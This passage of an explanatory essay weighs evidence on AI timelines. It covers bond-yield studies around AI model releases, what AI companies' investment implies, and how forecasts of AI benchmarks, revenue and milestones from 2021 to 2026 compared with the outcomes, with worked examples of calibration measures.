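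The new version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi tracked the yields on US government bonds around each date. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures. On average, yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outside experts had early access.

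Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus to judge whether each release was good or bad news about the pace of AI. They compared the site's median date for the first general AI 15 trading days before the release with the median 15 trading days after it. They classed the release as "faster" if the date moved earlier and "slower" if it moved later, which gave 17 faster releases and 13 slower ones.

Many other events moved bond prices in these years, so they needed to know how often equally large changes happen by chance. They first drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeated the analysis on each set. This test assumes that companies choose their release dates independently. In a second test, they dropped that assumption by keeping the real dates and sliding the record of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This required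 a long stretch of data after the last release, so they could use only 22 of the 30 dates. In a third test, they checked whether the releases rank in the same order by how far the Metaculus median moved and by how far yields moved.

Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no connection with yields. The p-values are adjusted for the many maturities Andrews and Farboodi examined.

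| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| All | Shifted yields | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 17 faster | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| Faster | Shifted yields | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 13 slower | Random dates | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Slower | Shifted yields | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All 30 | Matching ranks | 0.003 | 0.44 |

The faster releases account for the result. The rankings give more direct evidence that the groups differ than a clear fall in only one group, which would not prove a difference. Within 15 days of a release, the correlation between the change in the Metaculus median and the change in the ten-year inflation-protected yield was 0.61. Within 30 days it was 0.22, which could easily be chance.

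Longer windows include more unrelated news and also overlap. There were 16 releases in 2025, so the average trading day fell inside about two 15-day windows and four 30-day windows. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to divide each day's change in yields among the releases, but this works well only if yields respond to every release in the same way.

The pattern held in several other checks. Dropping any single date made little difference, including 14 March 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic both released models four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping certain sets of two or three dates made the result statistically insignificant, although yields still fell. For longer maturities, the falls after faster releases remained significant after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. They also remained significant when the random dates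 were drawn from days with other market news, such as Federal Reserve meetings. The S&P 500 and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia moved mostly as they did around random dates.

Yields fell after good news about the pace of AI but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest this is because the bad news was not very bad. They found that the probability on another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, rose by an average of 1.3 points around faster releases and by 0.5 points around slower ones. Nearly all of this evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, because the probability soon passed 95% and had little room to move.

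Some releases may also be in the wrong group because the Metaculus median drifts later as early dates pass without the milestone being reached. If the six weeks around a release held 1% of the probability in the August 2025 forecast, their passing would move the median about two months later even without bad news.

### Separating growth from uncertainty

The equation for r showed why one yield cannot separate expected growth from uncertainty. In an appendix, Andrews and Farboodi instead compare yields at several maturities. They convert these yields into forward yields, the rates that investors can lock in today for lending that starts in the future. If the ten-year yield is 2% and the 20-year yield is 2.5%, the forward yield for the second decade is about 3% a year, because 1.025²⁰ ÷ 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.03¹⁰.

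They assume that AI changes growth only after ten years, and that from then on it adds the same unknown amount every year. Investors have a mean μ and a standard deviation s for that amount. The forward yield for lending from year 10 to year 10 + n is then roughly

ρ + δ + γμ − ½γ²ns² + effects unrelated to AI.

Uncertainty is multiplied by n because an error about annual growth repeats every year. An investor who is wrong about growth by one percentage point will be wrong about the level of consumption by about 10% after ten years. The standard deviation of log consumption after n years is therefore ns, its variance is n²s², and dividing by n gives ns² per year. The effects of expected growth and of the chance of an extreme outcome do not depend on n.

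Suppose γ is 2 and s rises from 1% to 1.5%. The forward yield falls by 0.025 points when n is one year and by 0.25 points when n is ten, so the curve tilts. If μ falls by 0.1 points instead, the forward yield falls by 0.2 points at both horizons. A tilt therefore suggests that uncertainty has changed, while a parallel shift suggests that views of growth or extreme outcomes have changed.

Andrews and Farboodi found that forward yields on inflation-protected bonds fell by about 0.098 percentage points at all maturities around the average AI model release, compared with other dates. Only 1.3% of random sets of dates produced a larger fall. The fall varied little across maturities, well within the normal range, so they conclude that changes in uncertainty explain very little of it.

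This holds only for uncertainty about a growth rate that persists. If investors expected AI to make growth more erratic from year to year, good and bad years would partly cancel out, and the effect on the forward yield would not increase with n. All forward yields would fall together, just as they would if investors expected slower growth. The method avoids this problem only by assuming that such other effects are the same around AI releases as on ordinary dates.

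The parallel shift also has two possible causes. With γ at 2,

−0.098 = 2 × change in expected annual growth + change in the annual chance of an extreme outcome.

If investors changed only their growth forecast, they lowered it by 0.049 points a year. If they changed only the annual chance they assigned to an extreme outcome, they lowered it by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome here means either human extinction or an abundance so complete that nobody needs money, since a bond is worthless to its owner after either one. It fits equally well that investors raised their growth forecast by 0.1 points and lowered the chance of an extreme outcome by 0.298, and other combinations are possible too. Because two changes can't be identified from a single number, the method can't show whether investors became more or less optimistic about growth.

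Comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones gives limited evidence on whether extreme outcomes explain the fall in yields. Both kinds of bond become worthless after an extreme outcome, so a change in its probability should not affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio rose around releases at maturities of nine years and longer, so something else must also have changed. Lower expected inflation would be enough to explain the rise, and a change in the probability of extreme outcomes could still account for the whole fall in inflation-protected yields.

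The changes over 30 releases add up to 1.47 points of annual growth or 2.93 points of annual probability, which is hard to believe. An annual probability must start at 2.93% or higher to fall by 2.93 points, so in late 2022 investors would have seen about a 59% chance of extinction or total abundance within 30 years. News between releases could have kept pushing the probability back up, but it is more likely that the model leaves out something important. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call its assumptions implausible.

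### Other reasons for yields to fall

The equation treats the whole economy as one person. Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for unequal ownership of risky assets such as shares. If AI enriches shareholders but hurts wages, workers may save more in safe bonds and accept a lower return. For example, if impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and workers set the price of bonds, they would require a 3% return if they expected their consumption to grow by 2% a year, but 0% if they expected it to fall by 1% a year, even in a booming economy. In Maresca's main calculations, growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls almost to zero, and the extra return that investors require on shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

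This reverses the inference from low rates to late AI, but only if the future rich are unable or unwilling to borrow much against their expected gains. If they could borrow freely at nearly zero interest, they would spend some of the money now and push the rate back up. Chow and colleagues make essentially this point in their reply about inequality.

In Ricardo Caballero's explanation, yields can fall even if AI makes no one worse off and most people expect to consume more. Rich households save a larger share of their wealth than others do, so when an AI boom raises the value of their shares, total saving increases and interest rates fall. Low rates then help keep share prices high and investment cheap.

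Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that good news about AI makes government debt safer. Faster growth would bring in more tax, and investors would demand less compensation for the risk that the American government can't pay. The investment company PIMCO argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that this effect and extra saving may lower interest rates over the medium term, even if AI raises growth later. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of five-year insurance against an American government default hardly moved around AI model releases, although five-year yields fell. If government debt alone had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should also have widened after good news, but it did not. This counts against the explanation, but not decisively, because the same news could have made companies safer too.

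*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) raises a more basic doubt about what the bond market is reacting to. Nearly all the models in the 2025 study were closed, meaning that the companies kept their internal workings private. Björkegren added models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases. Long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points around closed releases and rose by about 10 around open ones, measured from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. The average effect across all 47 releases was close to zero.

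Open and closed models use similar technology, and Metaculus' date for general AI moved similarly around releases of both. If yields respond in opposite directions, they probably reflect more than when investors expect general AI. Investors may also care who will earn the profits, or how much companies will have to borrow to use each kind of model. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. Andrews and Farboodi's newer data run several months longer. When they added 14 open models from Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around faster releases, but the result was less statistically significant. Björkegren's finding that yields rose around open models is also less certain than the rest of his result, since some of his tests could not distinguish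 the rise from the general trend in yields.

### What AI companies' spending implies

Companies' spending on data centres gives some evidence of how much AI progress they expect. In 2025, the five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion, and analysts expected roughly twice as much in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask what the companies must believe to justify investing this much, since they risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

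In one model, productivity in the AI sector occasionally jumps. The size of a jump is chosen so that the model reproduces the investment seen or projected between 2024 and 2027, which gives a factor of about 2.7. In a scenario where 2028 and 2029 each have a 50% chance of another jump of that size, and each year brings at most one, there is a 25% chance of no jumps, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. Two jumps would multiply productivity by more than seven.

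The resulting scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030. Expected long-term growth is about 7% a year, with substantial risk around it. The safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors require on shares rises by about 3 points. If growth were certain to rise from 2% to 7%, the same assumptions would imply a rise of about 5 points in the safe rate. Uncertainty removes most of that rise, presumably because an extra dollar is worth little in futures where people are very rich, so those futures have little influence on the price of a bond. Low rates are therefore compatible with high expected growth if investors are uncertain enough, which makes them weak evidence that investors expect slow AI progress.

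Investment is better evidence of the expected payoff than of the uncertainty around it. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and brings in $40 million if there is no boom. A company that sees a 50% chance of a boom will break even on average if the data centre brings in $160 million in a boom. At a 25% chance, it has to bring in $280 million. The company builds the same data centre in both cases, but the standard deviation of its income is $60 million at a 50% chance and $104 million at 25%. Wachter and Wachter assume the 50% probability, so the width of their scenarios depends on an assumption that can't be tested with spending data alone.

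Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* adds that the results depend on assumptions about market power. In the model, companies keep building until one more data centre would earn no profit. A company that fears losing customers to a rival might build more than that, and its spending would overstate the growth it expects. Even without such fears, the method measures the beliefs of a few companies' managers, who may well be more optimistic than other investors.

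### From growth to a date

Converting an interest rate or an investment budget into a date for an AI milestone requires a forecast of how much growth the milestone would cause and how quickly. Chow and colleagues avoid this problem by including growth of 30% a year in their definition of transformative AI. Other forecasters expect far less growth from very capable systems. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist's growth forecast for 2050 was only one percentage point higher in the rapid-progress scenario than overall. With γ at 1, an investor who shared those views and became certain of rapid progress would want only about one extra percentage point of interest for lending in 2050. They could expect general AI within a few years and still buy bonds at ordinary prices.

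Delays between invention and use cause a similar problem. Suppose Samir expects machines to match human workers in 2030 but thinks companies will need 20 years to reorganise around them, while Tessa expects such machines in 2050 and thinks companies will adopt them at once. If both expect the same growth after 2050 and are equally unsure about it, they will pay the same prices for bonds of every maturity, even though they expect the milestone 20 years apart.

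## How forecasts compared with what happened

In 2021, paid forecasters expected the best AI system to score about 13% on a set of mathematics contest problems by the following June. It scored 50%. Their central forecast was too low, but a forecaster who expected 13% and was very unsure would still have allowed for 50%. A single miss can't show whether the centre was in the wrong place or the range was too narrow, but a series of forecasts can if each one includes a stated spread.

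### Measuring the centre and the spread

For each forecast, an analyst divides the error by the stated standard deviation:

z = (outcome − central forecast) ÷ standard deviation.

If the forecaster's distributions are right, z has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over many independent forecasts. An average far from 0 shows bias: the central forecasts tend to be too high or too low. A variance above 1 shows overconfidence, because the errors vary more than the forecaster allowed for.

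Ursula and Viktor, two invented forecasters, each forecast the scores on six benchmarks and gave each forecast a standard deviation of 10 points. The errors in the table are the outcome minus the forecast.

| Forecaster | Errors in points | Average z | Variance of z | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ursula | +12, +18, +15, +9, +21, +15 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Viktor | +20, −20, +15, −25, +25, −15 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 of 6 |

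Ursula should raise her central forecasts by 15 points. Viktor's are right on average, but his ranges should be about twice as wide. The last column shows interval coverage, the share of ranges that contain the outcome, which should be about 80% for 80% ranges. (On a bell curve, such a range reaches 1.28 standard deviations either side of the centre, or 12.8 points here.) Both forecasters' coverage is far below 80%, so coverage alone isn't enough to distinguish bias from overconfidence. The direction of the misses helps, because all four outcomes outside Ursula's ranges were above them, while Viktor's misses fell on both sides.

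Yes-or-no forecasts need a different measure. The Brier score is (1 − p)² if an event with a forecast probability of p happens and p² if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If Wanda gives each of ten events an 80% probability and eight happen, her average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If only five happen, it is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%.

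### Why twenty benchmarks are not twenty tests

A better AI model usually raises scores on many benchmarks at once. If ρ is the correlation between the z of any two benchmarks, then n of them carry as much information about bias as

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. Adding more hardly helps, because at this correlation even a thousand benchmarks are worth only two independent ones. An average z of 0.7 across 20 independent benchmarks would be about three standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of bias. At a correlation of 0.5 it is less than one standard error from zero, and a single unusually fast year could easily produce it.

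The same correlation can make overconfidence look like bias. If a forecaster states half the correct standard deviation, each z has a variance of 4. With a correlation of 0.9 between benchmarks, most of that variance is shared by all the benchmarks in a given year, and the variance among that year's z values averages only 0.4. An analyst would conclude that the ranges were too wide and the centre was wrong. Overconfidence could also explain Ursula's six results if they all come from the same year. Only results from several years could show whether the problem was overconfidence or bias.

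### Early surveys and the first contest

Zhang and colleagues compared the forecasts that researchers made in 2016 and 2019 with events up to 1 January 2022. The 2016 answers implied that 3.92 of the survey's milestones would be reached by then, with a 95% range of one to seven, and two were. The 2019 answers implied 1.65, with a range of zero to four, and one was reached. Neither difference was statistically significant. If anything, the researchers expected slightly too many milestones, although the 2016 survey asked when milestones would be feasible, and some may have been feasible without anyone having carried them out.

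The milestones that were reached give the opposite impression. A DeepMind system beat the human benchmark on Atari video games in March 2020. Respondents in 2016 had given this even odds by late 2033, and respondents in 2019, who answered five or six months before the announcement, had given it even odds by 2024. Another system beat top poker players in July 2019, about two years before the 2016 median forecast. But the milestones reached by 2022 would mostly be early ones, because the late ones had not happened yet. In 2016, for example, researchers gave even odds that AI would beat the best human players of *Angry Birds* by the second half of 2020, and it still hadn't by January 2022.

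The contest with the 13% forecast avoided this problem by fixing the dates in advance. Steinhardt's research group asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI Forecasting One Year In*). Each question had a prize pool of $5,000, and forecasters gave full probability distributions. For June 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of contest problems, and 57.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The results were 50.3% and 68%, both outside the stated ranges and far into the tails of the distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on recognising actions in videos, and somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool the system.

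The forecasts were narrow partly because Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% range for MMLU would have included the result without the limit. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. The score reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the group's distribution for 2026.

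The MATH result came from a paper released on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high if the paper had appeared a day later. Because no central forecast could have been close to both results, a good forecast needed a long right tail.

The outcomes in the next round surprised some forecasters less. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the June 2023 results were at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's range contained the MATH result, but the MMLU result was again far outside its range. Its median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimates that combining two methods available at the time would have given 74.2%.

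### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear war. The outcomes of 38 of these questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

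| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups' Brier scores on the Olympiad were much worse than a coin-tosser's 0.25, at 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts.

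If each figure is the chance given to progress at least as fast as what happened, a calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, with an average of 50%. If the four results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have an average as low as the superforecasters' about 0.1% of the time, and one as low as the experts' about 4% of the time. If the results were perfectly correlated, these chances would be 10% and 25%. The real correlation is somewhere in between, so the results are fairly strong evidence that the superforecasters were miscalibrated, but not strong evidence that the experts were.

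Both groups were too optimistic about two climate technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

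Individuals in both groups did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events that didn't happen and quantities that changed slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the extended trend.

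### Forecasts for 2025

A year-ahead survey by the AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through social media and a newsletter. They expected unusually fast AI progress, and half thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
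|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Four of the five results were above the forecast, two of them only slightly. Epoch AI finds that the benchmarks are quite correlated, so the four results are also weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Medians can't show whether the forecasters' ranges were wide enough.

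The forecasters made a larger error on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an old number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was probably about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, as the faster extrapolators would have done, gives only $19.2 billion. The forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

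They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability of models to act on their own, and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. All three levels rose, so the average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that its quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. At that pace, an event predicted to be two years away would take just over three. The estimate depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and their median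 is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to weight each category equally because they see computing power as less informative about capability.

The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would be 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. The estimated speedup of software research from AI was also lower than predicted, mainly because the authors later decided they had overestimated it at the start. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published curve, which contained an error.

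By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the overall pace of progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. The scenario described the future its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecasts, so this comparison is an imperfect test of those medians. It also can't test their uncertainty, because the scenario gave no range.

### What 2026 has added

Late in 2025, LEAP's median expert forecast a best score of 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026. GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%, which was the median forecast for 2030, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. The site replaces its problems regularly, so later scores may be lower, but the forecasting question will still resolve at 33% or more.

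The score is based on very few problems. A reader commented under the institute's post that the set had 15, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The earlier leaders had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time, and trying several models would raise the chance that at least one reached that score. The result is good evidence that the forecast was too low, but much weaker evidence that AI had made five years of progress in a few weeks.

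*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%, well above the institute's figure. The panel's forecast was too low on either figure. Todd found that other forecasts were also too low. LEAP's median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 75% by the end of 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. Most panellists expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July.

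LEAP's panellists slightly underestimated AI adoption. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The pooled distribution for that date had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, so the error was about 0.3 standard deviations.

The largest error was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027.

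Todd also scored his own formal forecasts, which is less common. Three of the five results fell inside his ranges, and in the other two, progress was faster than he forecast. If those were 80% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer of five right about 26% of the time, so five results are too few to judge whether his ranges were the right width. He attributes his errors partly to forecasting a pace halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one since, when progress stayed on the faster trend.

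### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of today's AI methods, predicted that within five years computers would read scans better than any radiologist and the profession would disappear. Radiologists still have jobs, and their number looks likely to grow. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes an interview in which Hinton gives two reasons for his mistake: cheaper readings led hospitals to carry out more scans, and he had based his idea of the job on one former student who only interpreted scans. Predicting the software's abilities correctly would not necessarily have prevented either error, because they concerned the demand for scans and the range of work radiologists do.

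Hinton was forecasting change in someone else's industry, but people in AI have also predicted progress in their own field too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several claims that failed. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025, defining AGI as the ability to prove theorems as well as he could. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which gives a Brier score of 0.36. If OpenAI's later proof is correct, he was less than a year early, but his forecast still missed its deadline. The sceptic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that, by the end of 2025, no single system would do more than four tasks on a list he had agreed with Miles Brundage.

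Todd found that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic. He suggests that readers who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. That correction moves the central estimate from six months to a year and adds a range where there was none. The leaders' claims are often hard to grade. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and whether he was right depends on whose code he meant.

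Forecasts without probabilities can't be checked for calibration. Benaich's annual State of AI Report graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate would show perfect calibration if he had given each prediction a 48% chance, and severe overconfidence if he had given each a 90% chance.

### Whether the scored questions favour fast progress

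In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks the predictions that AI would improve quickly were clearly right, but he sees little evidence so far for the predictions that it would transform the world. Most of the scored forecasts are about improvement. Researchers build benchmarks around tasks that a computer can grade, companies train their models to do well on them, and the questions resolve within a year or two. Effects on jobs take longer to appear and are harder to measure. A record made up mostly of benchmark forecasts will therefore tend to make forecasters look too cautious.

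Scoring questions before their deadlines makes this worse. A best score can't fall, so an analyst can tell in October that a forecast for December was too low, but can't yet tell that one was too high. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has this problem because it scored ten predictions for 2026 five months early. Its author had already concluded in March that a forecast of time horizons was too conservative. Todd's comparison in October has the same problem for its end-of-year questions. For AGI dates the bias runs the other way, because until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be shown to be wrong.

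Even so, the choice of questions can't explain the whole record. The tournament's organisers and the AI Digest chose their questions before anyone knew the answers, and forecasters still underestimated most of the AI benchmarks. Forecasters also underestimated revenue for both 2025 and 2026. However, they overestimated progress on altered images and SWE-bench Verified, as well as public concern.

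Some outcomes are also in dispute. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI models' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the benchmark questions that come with a market price and found that no forecaster, human or machine, reliably beat that price after correcting for the hundreds of forecasters tested. Copying the price would have matched the best of them, so parity on those questions is weak evidence of forecasting skill. A forecast of parity by mid-2026 could therefore count as right or wrong depending on which questions the grader used.

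None of these results measures the accuracy of the forecasts that matter most to many readers. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate against. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks, so a good short-term record does not show whose long-term view to trust.

### A test that needs no outcome

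Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, offer a way to check forecasts before anyone knows the answer. A forecaster gives an event a probability p today and revises it by d tomorrow. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is p(1 − p), and it falls by

p(1 − p) − (p + d)(1 − p − d) = d² − d(1 − 2p).

A forecaster who uses evidence properly can't predict the direction of the next revision, so d and the last term both average zero. The squared changes in belief should therefore add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p).

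Xavier, an invented forecaster, gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Over the next two years he revises it to 50%, 35%, 60% and 45%. His squared changes are 0.04, 0.0225, 0.0625 and 0.0225, a total of 0.1475. His uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), where p is his forecast probability, rises from 0.21 to 0.2475. Such large changes without a fall in uncertainty suggest that he overreacts to news.

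Yasmin also starts at 30% but moves to 80% in ten steps of five percentage points. Her squared changes add up to only 0.025, while p(1 − p) falls by 0.05, from 0.21 to 0.16. She has moved too little for what she has learned, as people do when they keep underreacting to news that points the same way. The test needs an average over many sequences to judge either forecaster, because even a careful one can receive confusing or one-sided news.

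None of the comparisons described here applies the formula to AI dates. Metaculus keeps past crowd forecasts, so an analyst could fix a deadline, such as the end of 2030, and follow the probability of arrival by then. The analyst could not use the median date, because the formula is about the probability of one fixed event. The results would still need caution, because a single model release can move forecasts for every deadline and every AI question at once. A hundred sequences might therefore provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. Changes in who takes part can also move the crowd's forecast.

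### Which correction would have helped

The 2022 MATH forecast should have had a wider range, but only on the upper side. For a bell curve centered on the forecast of 12.7%, the standard deviation would have to be about 19 points to put the actual result, 50.3%, two standard deviations above the center. That curve would give a 38% chance of a score below 6.9%, which AI had already reached when the contest opened. The extra probability belonged in a long right tail, to allow for the chance that somebody would publish a much better method in time.

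Shifting the central forecasts would have helped more where forecasters erred repeatedly in the same direction, as they did on revenue. It would not have helped on the 2025 benchmarks. Actual gains, measured from the scores when the survey opened, averaged about 1.2 times the median forecast gains. If a forecaster had known this in advance and raised every expected gain by a fifth, the average error on the four benchmarks scored in percentages would have gone from 10.1 points to 10.2. The forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld would have improved, but those for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath would have worsened by about as much.

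Giving more weight to experts would have improved the AI forecasts in the 2022 tournament, but the average probability given to the four AI results would still have been below 50%. Replacing the superforecasters with experts raises that average from 9.7% to 24.6%, a little over a third of the way to 50%. The same change would have increased the error in the hydrogen cost forecast by a dollar. In the 2025 survey, weighting people by when they expected HLMI would not have improved the forecasts, since those who expected it after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner.

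Knowing about recent results probably mattered more than job title. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, because they had missed the paper that had just raised the record to 50%. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard of the paper in time.
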